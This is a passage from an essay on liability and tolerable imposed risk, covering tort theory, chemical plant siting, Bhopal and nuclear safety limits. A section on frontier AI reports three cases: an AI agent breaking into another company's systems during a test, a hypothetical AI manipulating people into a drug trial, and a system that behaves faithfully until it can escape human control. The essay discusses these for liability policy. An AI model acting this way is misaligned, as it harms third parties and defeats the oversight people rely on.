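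Hurd first asks what the airline has gained at the householder's expense. The shipping company in *Vincent* saved its ship by letting the dock take the damage, but an airline gains nothing from a crash and loses an aircraft. If it took anything from the people below, it did so on all the days it flew over them safely, benefiting from an activity that endangered them. Hurd concludes that on Fletcher's theory the airline should pay for exposing people to risk whether or not it ever crashes. But tort law never awards damages without harm, so the theory does not describe the law it was meant to explain. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann would welcome a charge on risk itself, but Hurd offers three reasons to reject it.

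One objection is administrative, though Hurd does not put much weight on it. To decide whether the owner of a pit bull owes anything to a neighbour who keeps goldfish, an official would have to add up every danger the two neighbours pose to each other, including those from the goldfish owner's tractor, pond and store of poison.

Hurd gives more weight to her objection to the concept of risk. If physics determines what happens, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch never had any chance of hitting it, and calling the shot risky only describes what some observer didn't know. Fletcher therefore needs a standpoint other than either party's from which to compare their risks, but Hurd doubts that a person can wrong someone according to evidence that neither of them had. Comparing risks also requires sorting them into kinds, and she sees no principled way to choose among the possible descriptions.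 For example, an ocelot that pounces from high places and a safe hanging over the pavement could both count as "risks from above", along with golf balls and pigeons.

Hurd uses the safe again to make her moral objection. If you unknowingly walk under it and it does not fall, your life has gone no worse than if you had taken another street. The person who hung it there may deserve blame or even punishment, but Hurd thinks they have not wronged you in a way that calls for compensation.

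We can think of the duty to compensate as a guarantee that everyone under the flight path holds all the time. Like insurance, it pays out only after a crash, but it makes up for some of the insecurity beforehand. This reading keeps Fletcher's idea that compensation substitutes for security, and it explains why the courts wait for harm. It also weakens the objection that Fletcher should tax risk, which assumes that the payment returns an improper gain.

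The problem of sorting risks is serious for anyone who relies on reciprocity alone. It is smaller if we compare outcomes, such as each party's chance of being killed by the other. On that measure, it does not matter whether the ocelot and the safe both strike from above. The comparison still depends on what people know, but a legislature deciding in advance whether to allow blasting can only go by the evidence it has.

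Hurd herself grants that Fletcher's theory explains some puzzling legal rules, such as the rule that insane people must pay for the injuries they cause. Theories based on blame or deterrence do not easily explain this rule, because insane people are not to blame and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter them. Fletcher's theory can explain it because someone not restrained by reason imposes more risk than other people do.

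### Who could have avoided the harm, and who gains

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on nonreciprocal risk. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed.

A hiker who climbs a fence and walks past warning signs into a quarry during blasting faces a danger without endangering the quarry's operators in turn. But her claim against the quarry is much weaker than that of someone asleep in a nearby house. Suppose instead that a village blasts a channel to protect all its houses from floods, and a stone breaks one villager's window. The risk ran one way, yet all the villagers, including the window's owner, are the obvious people to share the cost.

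In the standard aircraft case, the householder can hardly avoid the plane, and the airline and its passengers get most of the benefit. Reciprocity may look decisive there partly because these other reasons support the same conclusion.

Slavny's two considerations, whether people can escape a risk and whether those exposed to it benefit, correspond to two of the four features. The size of the risk needs a separate test, since reckless drivers can endanger each other equally. Reciprocity explains why people who endanger each other equally can't single one another out for complaint. Without it, whoever creates the danger needs some other justification.

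### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Weil wants courts to class developing these systems as "abnormally dangerous". That legal category covers uncommon activities, such as blasting or keeping a tiger, that can seriously endanger others even when done carefully.

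An American who wants compensation from an AI developer generally has to prove negligence, which courts define narrowly. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed so large a car. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have built the system at all. A company that followed standard practice would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold.

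The proposal fits Fletcher's rule well. A handful of companies build these systems, and the strangers the systems might harm pose no similar danger to the companies. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability, using an incident from July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Porcaro warns that courts have traditionally applied strict liability only to injuries and property damage, so victims of data theft could not count on it.

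Legislatures could settle the matter. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defense that an AI model had acted unexpectedly, which would rule out most of the defense that worked for the blasters in the mink case. US congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

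For harms that a company can afford to pay for, liability does much of what Fletcher wanted. Victims get paid without having to work out what went wrong inside the company's laboratory. The company, which knows more about its systems than any regulator, has a financial reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. Weil argues that liability would slow development only when the expected damages approached the benefits, which is when society should want it slower.

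Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disagrees, because many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft but collect only part of what honest students and their future employers gained. It might then withdraw a tutor that did far more good than harm. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could also curtail the release of models that anyone may download and modify. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold developers of such models liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

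This is a good objection to making developers pay for every misuse of their models, but it is much weaker when a system does the damage itself. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basic rule, but would let a victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model had behaved much as a human criminal would. An agent that breaks into another company's computers seems to meet that condition.

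Liability may also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, because evidence that a company knew about a risk can help the people who sue it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

### When nobody can pay or be paid

Fletcher's rule assumes that whoever causes the harm can pay for it. Weil points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance. A worse disaster would cost the developer nothing more, so the threat of liability would not deter it. This includes human extinction, after which no lawsuit would be possible.

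Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. A system that deceives people like this might have done something far worse if it had waited for a better opportunity. The court would therefore make the company pay for both the injuries and the uninsurable risk it took by using such a system.

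The remedy works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Let *M* be the most that a company and its insurers can pay, and *N* the number of near misses for every catastrophe. The company has to pay 1/*N* of the cost of a catastrophe after each near miss, so the remedy can cover catastrophes costing up to *N* × *M*. Weil contrasts an *N* of 1,000 with an *N* of 10. If *M* is $100 billion, the limit is $100 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. If each life is valued at only $1 million, $1 trillion covers a million deaths. The deaths of all 8.2 billion people would come to $8.2 quadrillion. Covering that would take 82,000 near misses for each extinction, and the first few would put the company out of business.

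Near misses may also be rarest for the most dangerous systems. Weil notes that a system that better understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Punitive damages would do little to deter a company that expected its systems to fail this way, if they failed at all.

Even where the scheme deters, it does not compensate most of the people at risk. The patients in the drug trial would receive money for a danger that their neighbours and people in other countries also faced. The payment is close to the tax on risk that Hurd thought Fletcher's theory required, collected when someone suffers a small injury.

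In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu uses the term for harms, such as being killed, for which nobody can fully compensate the victim. After an ordinary fatal accident, compensation can at least support the victim's children. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, would rule out even that. Extinction would leave no children to support, and if people survived without control, no court could make whoever or whatever had taken control pay them.

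Fletcher's rule lets an airline fly over people who never agreed to it because they can claim compensation from the airline if something goes wrong. That claim would be worthless in an existential catastrophe, so a promise to pay cannot replace the security that people lose. Hurd's position also leaves them without compensation. She would say that a company that risked everyone's lives but avoided catastrophe had acted culpably but owed nobody anything, and if the catastrophe did happen, nobody could collect.

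Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, society may need to require official approval before companies deploy new systems. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before harm occurs in any case, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

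## Factories and chemical works: neighbours, siting and the chance to move

A chemical works imposes a one-way risk on its neighbours, much as an airline does on the people below, but the danger covers a small area. Someone who dislikes the risk can live a few kilometres away and still buy the product. European planners try to keep people out of the most dangerous places. They do not rely on the argument, sometimes made by defenders of dangerous plants, that the people who stay have accepted the risk.

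### Turning distance into safety

To find the risk at a particular house, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at the plant and estimates how often each would occur. The analyst then estimates the chance that each accident would harm someone at the house, given its distance, the wind and the weather. Multiplying the two figures for each accident and adding up the results gives the individual risk:

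R(x) = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident *i*, and pᵢ(x) is the chance that it harms a person at place *x*. A risk contour is a line on the map through places with the same risk.

Considine, Grint and Holden (1982), in *Bulk storage of LPG*, provide figures for an example. They imagined a site that keeps up to 3,000 tonnes of butane under pressure in two spheres, and estimated how often it would leak and how far the gas would drift before it was too thin to burn. Somebody would overfill a sphere about once in 5,000 years, and in ordinary weather the gas would stay flammable for about 150 metres. A sphere would burst about once in 170,000 years, but the gas could then drift two kilometres or more. If the wind blows towards any one house a twelfth of the time, the chance that flammable gas reaches the house falls like this:

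| Distance from the spheres | Releases that reach this far, per million years | Chance of gas reaching one house, per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 240 | 20 |
| 300 m | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 m | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2,400 m | 1.5 | 0.1 |

This calculation is crude. Some gas would catch fire before it arrived, and in very stable air the largest cloud could drift four kilometres. But moving from 150 to 300 metres cuts the risk to a twelfth, while moving from 300 metres to a kilometre cuts the remaining risk by only 70%. This is because the frequent leaks are small and stay near the plant, while nearly all the risk farther out comes from rare accidents that would engulf whole neighbourhoods.

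In *A basic approach for the analysis of risks from major toxic hazards*, Pape and Nussey made a fuller calculation for a hypothetical chlorine store, allowing for people who reach shelter indoors. The chance of a possibly fatal dose fell to about 1 in 10 million per year at 750 metres. That distance doubled when they assumed that the storage vessels failed ten times as often, and shrank to 300 metres when they assumed that it takes more chlorine to kill a healthy person. They thought such estimates were accurate at best to within a factor of about three, so a risk contour on a map looks much more exact than it is.

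### The limits for homes

The EU's Seveso III Directive takes its name from an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It requires governments to consider major accidents when they decide on new plants, changes to existing plants and new buildings nearby. In the long term, they must also keep appropriate distances between plants and places such as homes, public buildings and main roads. The directive sets no numerical limit, so each country chooses its own.

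In the Netherlands, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), a government decree, limits the risk at homes, other than scattered ones, to 1 in a million per year. The risk is the chance that an accident with a hazardous substance would kill someone who stayed there all year without protection.

Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) proposes the same figure, 1 in a million, for new plants in its draft *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), which went out for consultation in March 2026. The limit for people at workplaces outside the plant is 5 in a million, but it allows them about the same risk, because HSA calculates both figures for an imaginary resident who never leaves. A worker who spends 1,800 hours a year at the workplace is there about a fifth of the time, so their risk is roughly 1 in a million.

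The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which advises British planning authorities, draws three contours around a plant, at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. These figures are the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would severely distress everyone exposed, put some in hospital and kill about 1%. Death is therefore less likely on a British contour than on a Dutch or Irish one with the same number.

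HSE's advice depends on how many people would live or gather at the site and how easily they could get away. It does not object to one or two houses anywhere. It advises against an estate of 20 houses inside the innermost contour, against 50 houses or a primary school inside the middle one, and against a large hospital or a football ground inside any of the three. A local authority can overrule this advice, and ministers very rarely step in.

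A risk of 1 in a million per year is about a hundredth of the average American's risk of dying on the road. Drivers endanger each other and all benefit from driving, whereas the neighbours of a chemical works do not endanger it in return and may never use what it makes. This difference could justify holding the works to a stricter standard. HSE's rules partly reflect this by treating a new workplace for 100 or more people as more sensitive if it is outside the plant than if it is on the plant's own site, because the people outside get "no direct benefit from exposure to the risk".

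A limit on individual risk does not control how many people one accident could kill. HSA therefore also estimates *societal risk*, the chance that a single event kills many people. It multiplies the yearly frequency of an accident, in chances per million, by the number of deaths. A 1-in-a-million accident that kills 120 people scores 120, and so does a 10-in-a-million accident that kills 12. HSA always advises against a development if the total exceeds 10,000. That ceiling matches a British benchmark under which an accident that kills 50 people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years, or 200 chances per million each year (200 × 50 = 10,000). Under the same ceiling, an accident that killed 3,800 people could happen no more than about once in 380,000 years.

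These systems mainly affect newcomers. HSE aims to stop the number of people at risk from growing, and it advises only on proposed developments. A family already living inside the innermost contour has to rely on the plant's own precautions or move.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, began to escape from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The release lasted about 90 minutes, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*. Water had got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Broughton (2005) reports in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* that the plant's operators had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit and, three weeks earlier, had switched off the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas. The flare that should have burned off the gas had been out of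 service for three months.

Most of the people who died immediately lived in a poor settlement next to the plant. Planners had zoned the site for light industry and commerce, and at first the authorities only allowed the company to mix pesticides from fairly small quantities of imported chemicals. The company later began making the ingredients there too, which was much more dangerous. So anyone who settled beside the plant in its early years did so before it posed the danger that killed people in 1984.

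The settlers were poor, and land beside a factory is cheap. That same year, the state of Madhya Pradesh passed a law giving landless people leases on the urban land they already occupied, which gave them a good reason to stay. Broughton reports that the local government knew about the plant's safety problems but was afraid of losing a large employer.

Estimates of the death toll differ roughly tenfold. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives between 2,500 and 5,000 deaths. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reported in 2023 that Indian official records listed 5,295. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives at least 5,479. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at 3,800, but cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and another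 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The highest figure, 30,000, comes from *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*. Much of the difference comes from how long after the leak people kept counting deaths. Survivors who left the city also dropped out of the medical studies.

Union Carbide agreed in February 1989 to pay the Indian government $470 million. The sum was based partly on a disputed claim that only 3,000 people had died and 102,000 had suffered permanent disabilities. By October 2003, officials had awarded compensation to 554,895 injured people and 15,310 survivors of people who were killed. Bereaved families received $2,200 on average. Divided equally among all these claimants, the settlement comes to about $820 each.

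The Indian government had to cover any shortfall in compensation, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. The government later sought about $952 million more from Union Carbide's successors, DW reported, but the Supreme Court of India rejected the claim in *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023). Survivors marched to the derelict plant again in December 2026 to demand medical care, pensions and a clean-up.

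### What staying proves

*A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that a large share of the people who survived the Bhopal leak fled when the plant restarted to use up its remaining methyl isocyanate, and never came back. They were able to leave once they knew what the plant could do, though they lost a great deal by going. Few of them could have known before the leak, so their staying until then is weak evidence that they accepted the danger.

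Even people who know the risk may stay without accepting it. Suppose a family would pay $100 a year to be rid of a nearby plant, but moving would cost $10,000 and take the parents away from their jobs and the grandmother who looks after the children. Over thirty years, $100 a year comes to $3,000, so they stay. They would also stay if the plant were twice as dangerous. Their choice shows only that moving would be worse for them than living near the plant, not that they agreed to the plant or that its owners treated them fairly.

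David Hume made this point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Some philosophers had argued that anyone who remains in a country has consented to its rulers. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave. He compared the argument to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

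Moving a few kilometres is much easier than emigrating, so Hume's comparison is too strong for a well-paid tenant with a car. It fits the people in the settlement at Bhopal better. The argument that neighbours accept the risk because they could move away is weakest for the people who usually live closest to the plant.

People can also stay in order to object, so staying does not amount to consent. After Bhopal, the American company DuPont tried to build a nylon plant in Goa and negotiated a clause that freed it from all liability for accidents. Broughton reports that residents protested for nearly ten years until the company gave up on the site.

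### Who came first

The argument that neighbours can move away is stronger when the plant was there first. Housing near a known hazard costs less, so people who move there are compensated for the risk. Those who owned a house before the plant arrived get no such discount, and moving away does not recover the value their house lost. Janet Currie and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, studied about 1,600 openings and closings of toxic plants in the United States. House values within half a mile fell by about 11% when a plant opened. At that rate, the owner of a $300,000 house would sell it for about $33,000 less and also have to pay for the move.

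In the United States, people who live beside hazardous plants are poorer than average and more often Black or Latino. *Who's in Danger?* (2014), a report by the campaign group Environmental Justice and Health Alliance, examined the areas closest to 3,433 facilities that handle dangerous chemicals. Compared with the country as a whole, the poverty rate there was 50% higher, the share of Black residents 75% higher and the share of Latino residents 60% higher.

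These figures alone can't show whether companies chose poor neighbourhoods or poor people moved to where housing was cheap. Researchers have tested this mostly on hazardous waste facilities, by comparing who lived nearby when a facility opened with who lived there later. In *Coming to the Nuisance or Going to the Barrios?* (1997), Vicki Been and Francis Gupta found that companies had disproportionately chosen Hispanic areas, but found no substantial evidence that companies had done the same with Black or poor areas. They also found little sign that neighbourhoods changed much after a facility arrived.

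Paul Mohai and Robin Saha (2015), in *Which Came First, People or Pollution?*, argue that most earlier studies used a flawed method. Those studies compared districts that had a facility with districts that didn't, and so missed people who lived near a facility but just across a district boundary. Mohai and Saha instead counted everyone within a fixed distance of facilities that opened between 1966 and 1996, and found strong evidence that companies had put the facilities where poor people and minorities already lived. The neighbourhoods kept changing afterwards, but mostly in the same direction as in the decade or two before.

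Both studies count against the idea that most neighbours moved in after the hazard was there and accepted it in exchange for cheaper housing. But the studies cover waste facilities, and chemical works that opened long before 1966 may have a different history.

### Pay for dangerous work

Factory workers seem to have agreed to their risk more clearly than the neighbours have. They applied for the job, they know more about the plant, and they get paid. If dangerous jobs are otherwise no better than safe ones, employers should have to offer more money to fill them. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed studies of this extra pay in *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003). The median American estimate was about $7 million per expected death, so a worker who accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year earns about $700 more a year.

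If that figure is right, the plant compensates the worker for a specific danger. A neighbour facing the same danger gets nothing from the plant and, at most, pays a lower rent.

But the extra pay may not reach everyone. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, Peter Dorman and Paul Hagstrom (1998) found that, after allowing for differences between industries, only union members earned more for dangerous work. Many other workers in dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safe ones. Someone with few other offers may have to accept the danger and the low wage, for much the same reason that a poor family can't move away from the plant.

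Workers at the Bhopal plant were paid less as their jobs became more dangerous. As the plant lost money, its managers cut wages, staffing, training and the upkeep of safety equipment, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. A contract protects workers from this only if they can see the danger growing and can afford to quit.

### Keating: whoever profits should pay

In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000), the legal philosopher Gregory Keating argues that fairness requires that "those who reap the benefits also bear the burdens" of a dangerous activity. By this principle, it is unfair for a company to keep the gains from a plant and leave strangers with the injuries. It is also unfair for a few participants to bear the losses from an activity that benefits many, so the principle protects injured workers as well as neighbours, even if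 the workers received higher pay.

Keating asks what terms free and equal people would agree on, given that everyone needs some freedom to put others at risk and some security against being hurt. Suppose a plant has a million customers and, despite taking every reasonable precaution, injures ten neighbours a year at a cost of $100,000 each. If the law requires proof of negligence, each of the ten loses $100,000. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, it can charge each customer a dollar more a year, which takes very little freedom from the customers and gives the neighbours much more security.

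Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, traces this way of thinking to the growth of large businesses. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed in 1897 that tort law had developed to deal with isolated wrongs such as assaults, while the courts now dealt mostly with injuries from railways and factories. A business that runs for years can predict roughly how many people it will hurt and include the cost in its prices. Keating also relies on a 1968 case, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, in which a drunken sailor returning to his ship flooded a dry dock. The court made the government pay, because an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities.

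Fletcher rejected this kind of reasoning. He thought that spreading losses concerned how society should distribute its wealth, whereas tort law should be about what one person has done to another. Keating replies that his principle does concern what enterprises have done, because they created the risk and benefited from it. Fletcher and Keating often agree about neighbours, who pose no danger to the plant. They can disagree about customers and employees, whom Keating's principle covers whether or not they also put the enterprise at risk.

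Other critics object that an accident needs two activities. The plant leaked, but the family had also chosen to live next door, so without some finding of fault it is arbitrary to blame the plant alone. This is another form of the argument from exit. In reply, Keating's principle suggests asking who benefited. A family that gets nothing from the plant should not have to bear the losses from its accidents merely because it did not move. A family whose income comes from the plant is a participant and may have to bear some of the loss, but a share in proportion to its gains would rarely be the whole loss.

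Like Fletcher's rule, Keating's principle works only if the company can pay. Broughton cites an estimate that if Bhopal's victims had received as much as American asbestos victims, the bill would have exceeded the $10 billion Union Carbide was worth and insured for. The company later shrank to a sixth of its size and put a large part of its assets out of the victims' legal reach. Its shares rose 7% on the day of the settlement.

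### What the chance to leave protects

The chance to move away is therefore poor evidence of consent. But a hazard that people can move away from affects a limited area, which limits how many people it can harm. Considine and colleagues compared a site close to housing with one that had no homes within a kilometre. At the housing density they used, 4,000 people per square kilometre, a circle of that radius would hold about 12,500 people. If planners keep the circle empty, the people who would have lived there are safe from all but the largest releases, even if they have never thought about the plant.

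At Bhopal the gas spread about seven kilometres, and estimated concentrations fell from over 25 parts per million in the worst-hit areas to below 1 in the least affected. If the land within a kilometre of the plant had been kept empty, there would have been no settlement where most of the immediate deaths occurred, though this would not have protected the whole city.

When a disaster is limited to one area, people outside it can also help. Bhopal's four main hospitals were soon overwhelmed, and the city had no plan for mass casualties, but the rest of India still had working hospitals, courts and a parliament. These institutions did far less for the victims than they should have, though parliament did pass the Environment Protection Act in 1986. Since 1994, large projects have needed an assessment of their environmental risks before they can start, according to *Establishing the National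 Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*. Critics of AGI development fear a disaster that would affect everyone, so that nobody outside it could help.

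## Nuclear power stations: numerical limits on an imposed risk

Radioactive fallout can travel much farther than the gas at Bhopal did, so planners cannot protect everyone by keeping homes away from a reactor. Nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the risk a power station may impose on people who never chose it and cannot easily escape it. Before a station opens, they expect its operator to show that it will meet those limits.

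### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk is acceptable. He assumed that accident records reveal which risks a society accepts, and that these preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. For each activity, he plotted deaths per hour of exposure against the yearly dollar benefit to each participant. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as electricity generation. He also thought that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

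If that were true, a tenfold increase in benefit would cancel the thousandfold penalty for imposing a risk on people. Anyone with high enough hopes for a technology could justify almost any danger from it.

But Starr's data do not support the rule. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) fitted curves to his points and found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve used only three points, because it left out natural hazards, which have no benefit. The two curves crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks depended on the level of benefit. One of the three points, electricity, was also very uncertain. Starr valued its benefit at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method.

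Starr had also relied on data about miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the work, risk rose only in proportion to the remaining pay.

Even perfect data would not show that people accept the involuntary risks they live with. Someone who stays near a chemical works, for example, has not necessarily consented to the risk.

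### Dread and unfamiliarity

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The respondents thought most of the current risks were too high and saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit, but they were willing to allow more risk where the benefit was greater. So Starr may have been right that benefits matter, but these people did not think society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit.

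*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, that accounted for much of how people judged a hazard. People dread a hazard when they cannot control it, when it could kill many people at once, or when its risks and benefits fall on different people. They find a hazard unfamiliar when it is new or invisible, or when the harm takes years to appear. Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts, whose rankings mostly followed the number of deaths, put it twentieth. Americans who answered similar questions almost forty years later ranked the risks in much the same order, though dread influenced their judgments more than before.

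Much of what Slovic calls dread concerns things that matter morally, such as whether people can escape the hazard and whether those at risk benefit from it, so the public was not simply wrong about nuclear power. Someone may know exactly how few people nuclear power kills in a normal year and still object on these grounds. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason to object to a hazard, though it is a good reason to doubt an estimate of its risk.

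The public and experts disagree much less about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites surveys in which college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, and AI experts at 3%.

### The British limits

In 1986, after a public inquiry into a new power station at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988 and revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE calls a risk tolerable if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it, and acceptable if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

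HSE started from the risks that workers already faced. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group in British industry ordinarily accepted, so HSE made this the limit for workers. Because members of the public have less choice about the risk, HSE thought their limit should be at least ten times lower. After an inquiry, it adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations.

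| Chance of death per year | How HSE treated it in 1992 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should face in any industry |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for any member of the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

HSE estimated that most people living near a modern station would face a risk of about 1 in a million or less, from normal operation and accidents together.

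The limit of 1 in 10,000 was also the average Briton's risk of dying on the road at the time, and British regulators themselves made the comparison. British roads now kill about 1,600 people a year, or roughly 1 person in 40,000. Because the roads have become safer, a plant that ran at the limit would now be about four times as dangerous to its most exposed neighbour as traffic is to the average person.

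The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from HSE in 2014, explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that these limits are guidance for its inspectors and not law, apart from some legal limits on radiation doses. The law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when it is already below 1 in a million. An operator must therefore adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. No court has said what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, but ONR takes a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks.

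A new valve might cut the yearly risk of death for each of 1,000 neighbours from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. Over forty years, it would prevent one death on average. If officials value that at £2 million, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would support spending up to £2 million. If the operator had to spend up to ten times the benefit, the limit would be £20 million. British law therefore uses probabilities and costs but gives the neighbours' safety more weight than the operator's money, which Fletcher's reasonableness test does not require.

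### Accidents that kill many people

A reactor accident could give ten million people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer. Hardly anyone would notice such a small change in their own risk, but about 100 people would die. Nuclear regulators therefore limit societal risk as well as individual risk, as HSA does around chemical plants.

In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR says that the total yearly chance of accidents at one site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should be no more than 1 in 100,000. The objective is 1 in 10 million. The British benchmark for other industries, scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, would allow an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years, so the nuclear limit is ten times stricter.

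Because this limit applies to each site, the national risk grows with the number of sites. Twenty sites at the limit would together have a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing at least 100 people. In 1988, HSE suggested limiting a whole programme of reactors to one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it thought there must be some maximum number of reactors but could not say what it was, partly because utilities would propose new stations one at a time. Häggström's worry about approving each new AI model separately also applies to nuclear stations.

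The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals in August 1986. Nobody should bear a significant additional risk because of a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC also set numerical targets for individual risk. For the average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the death rates of the time, these targets were about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

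The American numbers limit large disasters less strictly than the British ones. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the American goal of a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 500,000 allows 0.2 deaths a year among them. An accident that killed 2,000 of them once every 10,000 years would meet that goal, but it would happen ten times as often as the British limit allows. The American goal also excludes deaths farther away.

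Both countries are now reconsidering their rules. In Britain, a taskforce complained in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that regulatory guidance was pushing risks "far below everyday standards" at great cost. The taskforce also called on the government to define tolerable nuclear risk itself, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications were more than 90 days late by the end of September. ONR (2026) has proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators".

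The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to keep its limits on radiation doses but drop the requirement to keep exposure below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", according to McDermott (2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The radiation physicist Emily Caffrey told Brumfiel (2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*) that the requirement was a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter precautions. Without it, doses near the limit could become normal, although the limit was meant to mark the worst tolerable case.

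### From a failed pump to a damaged core

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly. Engineers instead estimate it from the failures that could lead to an accident, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works, and they use records of similar equipment to estimate how often each system fails. They then multiply the frequency of each initiating event by the chance that the protections against it fail, and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's fuel would be seriously damaged. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

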